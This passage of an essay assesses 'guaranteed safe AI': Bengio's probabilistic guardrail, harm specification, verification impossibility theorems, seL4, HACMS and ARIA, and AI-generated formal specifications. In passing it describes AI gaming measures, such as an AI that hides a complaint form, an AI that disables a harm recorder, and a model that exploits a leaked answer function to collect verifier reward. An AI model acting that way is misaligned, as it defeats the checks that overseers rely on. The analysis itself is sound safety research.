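With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds at every step and for every action, even if the data change over time. The guarantee requires α to be smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory.

The proof uses the same principle as the betting monitors for exchangeability. If the data come from the true theory, the inverse of that theory's posterior does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. This means the true theory's posterior probably never falls below δ times its prior. That is enough to keep the theory on the list, because the posteriors add up to 1.

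Suppose there are three theories with equal priors, δ is 1% and α is 0.003. After some data, the posteriors are 90%, 9.5% and 0.5%. Under these theories, the chance that an action causes harm is 0.1%, 0.5% and 60% respectively. The average risk, weighted by the posteriors, is about 0.4%, so a guardrail that blocks actions with an average risk above 1% would allow this one. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail would block it, because the third theory is still on the list and predicts a 60% chance of harm.

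If nobody had thought of the third theory, the highest estimate would have been 0.5% and the guardrail would have allowed the action, even if the third theory was true. The bound is therefore guaranteed only if the true theory is among those considered and has a prior above zero. Otherwise, the method may settle on whichever listed theory fits ordinary data best, and that theory can be badly wrong about a rare disaster. Smith's example of the missing moon shows the same problem, since a thousand models of the sky do not help if all of them leave out the moon.

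Users also have to choose α without knowing the prior of the true theory, because they don't know which theory it is. With 1,000 equally likely theories and δ at 1%, α must be below one in 100,000. Such a low value keeps many implausible theories on the list, and one of them will often predict harm.

Bengio and colleagues saw this in a simulated game in which a program repeatedly chose one of ten actions to earn rewards. An unusually high reward meant a fatal explosion. There were 1,024 possible theories of how the rewards worked. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action. With a large α, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging over the theories. The true theory was always among the 1,024, so the game did not test what happens when the true theory is missing.

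Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many deaths when its limit was a 10% risk per action, because 25 such actions carry a total risk of about 93%. Nobody can calculate the posteriors exactly for realistic problems, so Bengio and colleagues expect to estimate them with neural networks. They list as an open problem how to stop the AI that proposes actions from learning to exploit errors in those estimates. The guardrail, which was meant to avoid trusting one neural network, could then be as vulnerable to adversarial inputs as the image classifiers were.

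### Specifying harm

A guarantee also needs a specification of harm that matches what people care about. The certified digit classifier and the collision-avoidance networks both had proofs of the wrong property. Specifying the right property is much harder for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice is harmful depends on facts about the user and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Dalrymple and colleagues consider forbidding advice that the AI believes to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to determine what an AI believes.

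Engineers often replace a vague idea with something measurable. A hospital, for example, might use the number of complaints to measure harm. That number may be a good guide until an AI starts to minimise it, perhaps by making the complaint form harder to find. This is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The better the AI is at planning, the more accurate the specification has to be.

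Learning the specification from people does not fully solve the problem either. Someone who always takes the stairs may want exercise or may fear lifts, and any amount of data about their climbing would fit both explanations. Dalrymple and colleagues report that most sources of data, even in unlimited quantities, leave this kind of ambiguity about people's goals.

Bengio and colleagues describe a case where the harm signal could mean either that harm has occurred or that the system has *recorded* harm. These two theories predict the same data as long as the recording works, so no evidence can favour either. An AI could then avoid "harm" by disabling the recorder. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories on its list and can block the first attempt at tampering, provided the correct theory also counts tampering as harmful.

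Specifications are easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can define in logic what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but "the car does not hit anyone" is fairly clear. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidates conflict.

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI also argue that most approaches to AI safety need a formal goal of some kind, so the difficulty of specifying one is not unique to theirs. This is only partly convincing, because a company that trains a chatbot on a rough goal can correct it when users report problems. A proof based on the same rough goal could lead to the security theatre that worried Cullen and colleagues.

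### Finding and checking the proof

The premise about proofs looks the most promising. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, so people would not have to trust the AI that found them. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a Python program of only 300 lines that can check a large library of mathematics. In 2023 they expected AI to overtake people at proving theorems soon, and AI has since become very good at it.

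Hatfield-Dodds calls the parameters of large neural networks completely intractable to reason about, and points out that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. He adds that a proof that treats floating-point numbers as real numbers would be irrelevant. Murray's certifier suggests that this objection to real-number proofs is too strong, since accounting for rounding errors had little downside on several tasks, though the networks were tiny by comparison.

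Engineers can avoid proofs about large networks in two ways. They can verify each action or plan instead of the network that produced it, but this again depends on the world model. Or they can replace the network with verified code, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary code can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Tegmark and Omohundro also worry that only an AGI could explain everything it knows as code, and by then it might be too late.

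The checker must also be sound, which some neural-network verifiers were not, but 300 lines are much easier to inspect.

### What the impossibility results prove

Two papers from 2026 seem to threaten the premise about proofs more fundamentally. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, April 2026) concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy once the cases are complex enough. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given piece of data. A million random digits almost certainly have far higher complexity than a million zeros.

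Suppose a sound verifier could prove, for some huge number n, that a particular case complies with the policy and that its complexity is above n. A short program could then search through all proofs until it found this one, and print the case. The case would therefore have a short description, which contradicts the proof. So for large n, the verifier can never prove both statements about the same case.

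This theorem is correct, but Hasan's conclusion does not follow from it. A verifier can certify that a case complies without proving that the case is complex. For example, if the policy is that the output must be an even number, the verifier can certify every compliant case by checking the last digit, however complex the rest of the case is.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, November 2026) gives a sound argument for a similar conclusion about programs. The argument concerns a gatekeeper that reads programs and must decide whether they will ever open a locked safe. One program tries to solve a puzzle and opens the safe only if it succeeds, so the program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A gatekeeper that could certify every safe program, and no unsafe one, could therefore confirm that any endless computation will never finish. Alan Turing's work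 on the halting problem shows that this is impossible.

Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given gatekeeper cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound gatekeeper can never issue that certificate, because doing so would make the program unsafe. The program therefore searches forever and never opens the safe, which makes it a safe program without a certificate. It is at most a fixed amount longer than the gatekeeper's checking code.

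A time limit makes the question answerable. If programs may run for up to an hour, the gatekeeper can run each one for an hour and watch. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must, on some programs, take roughly as long as running them would. A faster checker has to make mistakes or sometimes decline to answer.

Particular systems can still be certified. The theorem shows that every sound gatekeeper fails to approve some safe programs, but the program an engineer wants to run need not be one of them. A program that stores a number, returns it and stops is obviously safe. Engineers can write programs in a style that makes proofs easy and reject everything else. The Linux kernel already does this with small extension programs, accepting only those it can prove safe and rejecting some harmless ones.

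According to Pérez-Acle, this is enough exactly when the gatekeeper has a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The list may omit any other safe programs. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and running them for 128 steps exposed every unsafe program whose status was known. Programs that defeat the gatekeeper seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. That is only partly reassuring, because guaranteed safe AI is meant to handle an AI that might write them. Such an AI could only waste a sound gatekeeper's time or get a safe program rejected, and could not get an unsafe program admitted.

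The theorems also do not address the harder premises. In Pérez-Acle's model, opening the safe is a labelled instruction in the code, so the gatekeeper does not need a theory of what counts as harm or of how the world will respond.

### Matching the machine to the proof

The deployed system may differ from the one in the proof. Rounding errors, shuffled training batches and Spectre all created such differences. Rowhammer, an attack that reads the same part of a computer's memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring parts, creates another. A correct program can then compute with altered data. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through such physical weaknesses.

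Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the proofs to the hardware, including sensors that detect tampering and circuits that then erase secret keys. But they list a practical theory of provable hardware as an unsolved problem, and add that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any physical device.

The Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, shows what engineers could already prove. They used a formal tool to check the design of its landing-navigation system for errors under all permitted inputs. The proof did not cover the descent through the atmosphere or possible transistor failures on the way.

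A buyer also needs to know that the machine they receive is the one described in the proof. A certificate is easy to check, but it is hard to check every chip and wire for a manufacturing defect or a hidden modification. The user of an online chatbot sees only its answers and cannot tell which program produced them. Dalrymple and colleagues hope certificates will let rival countries verify each other's AI with minimal trust, and they compare this with nuclear treaties. But those treaties depend on inspecting nuclear sites, and AI treaties would similarly need inspectors with access to the computers.

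Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the system in use and switching to a simple backup controller if the world model starts to look wrong. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down safely unless the verifier approves it again. A shorter period makes the proof easier because it has to cover less time. As with the water tank, these precautions can come too late, for example if the first sign of a wrong model is a virus that has already escaped.

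### Proofs for narrow tasks

Supporters also point to tasks where the premises are much easier to satisfy. Dalrymple and colleagues list computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time, and DNA synthesis machines that cannot make certain known pathogens. Dalrymple was then at ARIA, a British research agency that funds work on guarantees of this kind.

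The DNA machine shows how much a narrow task can simplify the problem. The machine could make only sequences that a biosafety committee had approved and digitally signed, so nobody would have to prove that a sequence is harmless. The specification would then concern signatures, which mathematicians understand well, and the proof would need no model of the human body. The committee could still misjudge which sequences are harmful. A criminal could also use an older machine that doesn't check signatures. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want worldwide standards for powerful hardware, but no theorem can establish that every country will enforce them.

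Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for making capable AI safe. If a company builds an AI that only gives advice, someone can ask it for the best next action, pass the answer to a robot and repeat. A few lines of code turn the adviser into an agent, and a proof about the adviser alone does not cover what the agent does.

One suggestion from the debate is to rename the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means roughly "apart from". The name is clumsy, but several people on both sides liked the idea, and it would make overclaiming harder. The DNA machine's certificate would state that the machine makes only approved sequences, provided that the committee's signing key is secret, nobody has replaced the chip and the sensors work. Researchers could measure their progress by how many of these conditions they remove.

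## Verified software as a narrower use of proof

Ordinary software, like the DNA machine, avoids most of the difficulty of building a world model, because the definition of the programming language provides most of that model. The definition gives exact rules for what each instruction does, so engineers don't have to discover how a program behaves, as they would for a hospital.

A typical specification has two parts. The precondition states what the program may assume about its input, and the postcondition states what must be true of its output. The theorem to prove is

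for every input x: if Pre(x), then Post(x, program(x))

For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the precondition could be that the list isn't empty. The postcondition could be that the result is in the list and that nothing in the list is larger.

A small checker can confirm a proof of this kind no matter who wrote it, but people still have to trust the specification, the checker and everything the program relies on that the proof doesn't cover.

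### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers. Its developers had proved that the code follows a protocol, the set of rules that keeps the copies consistent. Programmers often get such protocols wrong.

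The search found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols. Eleven were in or around the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications.

The connecting code often violated assumptions that the proof relied on. Verdi's server assumed that a client's request always arrives in one piece, and it crashed when one arrived in two. It also deleted its old backup before it had finished writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data. In another case, the proof ignored the machine's limit on one type of memory, and a server ran out of it when another server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. Nine of the eleven bugs could make servers crash or hang.

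The worst tool bug was in the program that ran IronFleet's verifier. It stopped reading the verifier's output before the message that the prover had crashed, so it approved any program, including one that asserted "false". The prover did crash in the version IronFleet distributed, because the package contained incompatible files.

IronFleet's specification did not require servers to carry out each request only once, although the program did so. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection against duplicate requests by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. In a bank, such a change could mean paying the same bill twice. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not consider it a bug. In Chapar, an assertion in an example program could never fail because it repeated a condition the program had just tested.

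Four widely used systems without proofs had 12 reported protocol bugs in a single year. The counts aren't directly comparable, because those systems had far more users and features and the verified ones were research prototypes. But eight months of searching the verified systems without finding a protocol bug is good evidence that the proofs removed the errors they covered. Fonseca and colleagues explain that a bug in a proved component can survive only if a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it. A bug in the connecting code can survive without a second mistake.

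Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, show the same pattern. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how John Regehr tested C compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, but only in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. Testing that used about six years of computer time found no errors in CompCert's verified middle part, but found some in the same part of every other compiler tested.

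### What seL4 assumes

The developers of the operating-system core seL4 publish a list of what their proof takes for granted. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, it includes:

- about 340 lines of low-level code, on one common type of processor
- about 1,200 lines that start the system
- hardware that works as specified and that nobody has tampered with
- correct management of the processor's caches
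- devices that don't overwrite the core's memory.

The proof that secrets don't leak also doesn't cover timing, which Spectre exploited. For one part of the memory system, the developers worked out by hand which conditions the proof needs, and they admit they could have missed one.

On some processors, the list of assumptions no longer includes the compiler, because a further proof covers the machine instructions. The developers think more proofs could in theory remove the remaining assumptions about code, but never all those about the physical world. They advise anyone worried about the proof to worry instead about the assumptions, which are "much more likely to cause problems".

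A list like this helps reviewers see where to look, and about 1,500 lines of unproved code are much easier to inspect than a whole operating system. The list leaves out properties that nobody stated, however, and seL4's developers note that users may expect behaviour that the proofs do not cover.

### Attacks on a verified helicopter

HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, tested whether verified software withstands real attackers. It first gave professional hackers six weeks with several vehicles, including a small quadcopter. The hackers took over the quadcopter in flight and locked out its operator.

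Researchers then rewrote most of the drone's software. They proved that it was free of a large class of memory errors and that it ignored any message without the right credentials. The attackers had another six weeks and all the source code and design documents, but could not break in.

In the next, harder test, the researchers put seL4 on one of the drone's computers and divided it into two compartments, one for the critical software and one for an ordinary, unverified camera program. They set up Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots, in a similar way. This time the attackers started with full control of the camera's compartment. They could destroy the camera program, and did so during a drone flight, but they could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight.

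Proof accounts for only part of these impressive results. The original drone accepted commands from anyone, so some of the improvement came simply from making it check who sent them. The rules also excluded physical access and attacks on the hardware. The proof that the drone acts on every valid message applies only to messages that reach it, so an attacker could still block commands by jamming the radio.

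Proofs also took a lot of work. Fisher and colleagues report that seL4 took two person-years to design and write and another eleven to prove correct, plus nine spent on the proof tools. They advise engineers to verify only selected components, such as seL4, that can protect the unverified software around them.

### ARIA's change of course

The British research agency ARIA started its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with a much broader aim. It wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build support for a rule that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. The plan set aside £18 million for a non-profit team to develop the necessary machine learning.

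In November 2025, ARIA stopped the selection of that team shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that commercial AI had improved faster than expected. He thought that ordinary AI progress would soon supply many of the abilities the team was meant to develop, and that ARIA would probably not have picked any of the applicants.

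ARIA decided to spend more on the tools that AI systems would use to write models, specifications and proofs. The original tools were mainly for controlling physical systems, but the new ones would also cover software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading example was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

The agency later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives a further reason for the change. The physical projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI than as a general chatbot. The agency had thought that companies might not make risky AI openly available, but rapid progress proved this wrong.

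Dalrymple has since become an adviser, and Nora Ammann directs the programme. In the new plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves the £18 million to the tools and adds that an international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software, and is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, and its new plan still includes formal models of power grids, epidemics and the climate. It has not said that the world models in guaranteed safe AI cannot work, though critics of the approach might read the change as an admission of that. Without the cancelled round, however, the programme will produce less evidence on whether such models can be good enough.

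As of December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to attempt proofs that would otherwise be too hard. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate group attacks each finished system. This setup closely resembles HACMS, whose former leader, Kathleen Fisher, now runs ARIA.

### What cheap proofs can fix

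ARIA's new plan depends on AI greatly reducing the work needed to produce proofs, which is already happening. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes the work of writing proofs by hand as the main reason verified software is rare. Its researchers gave whole theorems to Claude Code, a general programming tool with no special training in proof, and let it write the complete proofs.

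In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) set a larger task. They wrote specifications in the proof language Lean for 43 software projects and asked AI agents to produce both the code and the proofs. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, completed 27 projects in at most 90 minutes each. It proved 87% of the individual specifications, but the rest often depended on facts about the whole project that it failed to discover. Newer models would probably do better.

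If proofs took much less work, engineers could also verify the connecting code, which could prevent many bugs of the kind that Fonseca and colleagues found, and they could shorten seL4's list of assumptions. But easier proofs would not have revealed that IronFleet's specification allowed duplicate requests. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification, so reviewing and testing specifications matters more when AI writes the proofs. Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which people will need to audit carefully.

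The danger is greater if AI also writes the specifications, since a specification that guarantees nothing is the easiest to verify. If a precondition is always false, for example, the proof is still correct but the guarantee applies to no input. *SpecRL* (2026) presents a training method that gives no reward for a precondition that is always false or a postcondition that is always true. Without this rule, an empty specification that passes could score higher than a serious attempt that fails.

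A reasonable-looking specification can have loopholes too. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that some specifications already contained a function for computing the answer. During training, a model called that function instead of writing the program and received the verifier's reward.

### How often AI writes bad specifications

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this on 903 incorrect C programs that people had written for programming contests. Each AI model was given the task description and the faulty program, but not told that the program was faulty, and wrote a specification. A faithful specification should make verification fail, because the program doesn't do what the task requires.

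| Result | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, program rejected | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Wrong, program rejected anyway | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Copied the program's error, program approved | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Too weak, program approved | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Invalid or impossible to classify | 479 | 495 | 506 |

Only about a quarter of the specifications were clearly faithful. Approvals of faulty programs are the most dangerous result, and most came from specifications that described what the program did instead of what it should do. For example, if a program that should return the largest number in a list returns the last one, such a specification would require the last number.

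GPT-5.5 approved only 33 of the faulty programs (3.7%), but with the same kind of prompt it verified only 126 of 500 correct programs. If correct and faulty programs were equally common, about one in eight approved programs would be faulty. These figures may understate how well the models would perform in current use, because they ran with their reasoning mode switched off. Some of the specifications that the researchers could not classify may also have been good.

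For GPT-5.5, repeated feedback from the verifier raised the number of correct programs verified from 110 to 166, but slightly lowered the number of successes on faulty programs, from 256 to 251. A failed verification doesn't show whether the specification or the program is wrong, so the model may change a good specification to match a bad program.

*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable picture on simpler tasks. The study asked models to specify 164 small programs, then tried to prove that each specification accepts known correct outputs and checked that it rejects deliberately wrong ones. The best model, from late 2025, passed on 46 tasks, or 28%. However, 36 of its specifications failed because they broke the rules of the formal language, and many others failed because the AI prover could not finish the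 proofs. Even with specifications written by human experts, the same prover completed the proofs for correct outputs on only 50 tasks. The 28% pass rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the model misunderstood a task. Every specification that accepted all the correct outputs also rejected the wrong ones, so overly weak specifications were not the main problem.

A program can pass verification without being checked for correct answers. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) recreated an earlier method in which AI writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the attempts on one set of tasks, but about 95% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, it had checked such things as whether they would finish running, but not whether they would give the right answer. The example the AI had to imitate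 had no postcondition either, so the AI was not cheating.

Vempaty and colleagues' method requires every component to have a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11% of its fully verified programs on one set of tasks and 15% on another failed hidden tests. They caution that some of these failures may come from errors in translating the programs or in the tests themselves.

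### How to test a specification

Vempaty and colleagues' program can catch the emptiest specifications by checking whether a postcondition mentions the separate specification, which takes less than a hundredth of a second. It cannot check whether that specification is any good, and it also rejects useful postconditions that are written out in full.

Running a specification on right and wrong outputs is more informative. For the list program, someone could test the specification with the list 5, 3, 7 and the wrong answer 0. A specification that requires only a result of at least 0 would accept this answer, which shows that it is too weak. Vempaty and colleagues applied a strict set of such checks to the specifications of 1,316 programs that had passed both verification and the hidden tests, and only 41% met all of them. A program can therefore be right even though its specification is not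 good enough to show it.

Engineers can also damage the program on purpose and see whether verification still succeeds. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that makes such changes at random. It rediscovered IronFleet's missing protection against duplicates, but needed between 18 and about 8,000 attempts on average, depending on the part of the program. They also tried proving consequences of the specification. When they combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter, they could prove that a single request to add one might leave the counter at any value.

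Proof can also expose the opposite fault, a specification that no program could meet. In *Vero*, an agent may submit a proof that a specification is impossible or that several specifications contradict one another. These proofs revealed several errors that human reviewers had missed. But Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show whether a specification that can be met is the right one, so people still have to read every specification.

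Some programs are harder to specify than others. A compiler's specification is short, because it requires only that the translated program behave as the original does. Fisher and colleagues point out that an operating-system core can't be specified so briefly. They give this as one reason the seL4 core took 13 person-years to write and prove, while the CompCert compiler took three.
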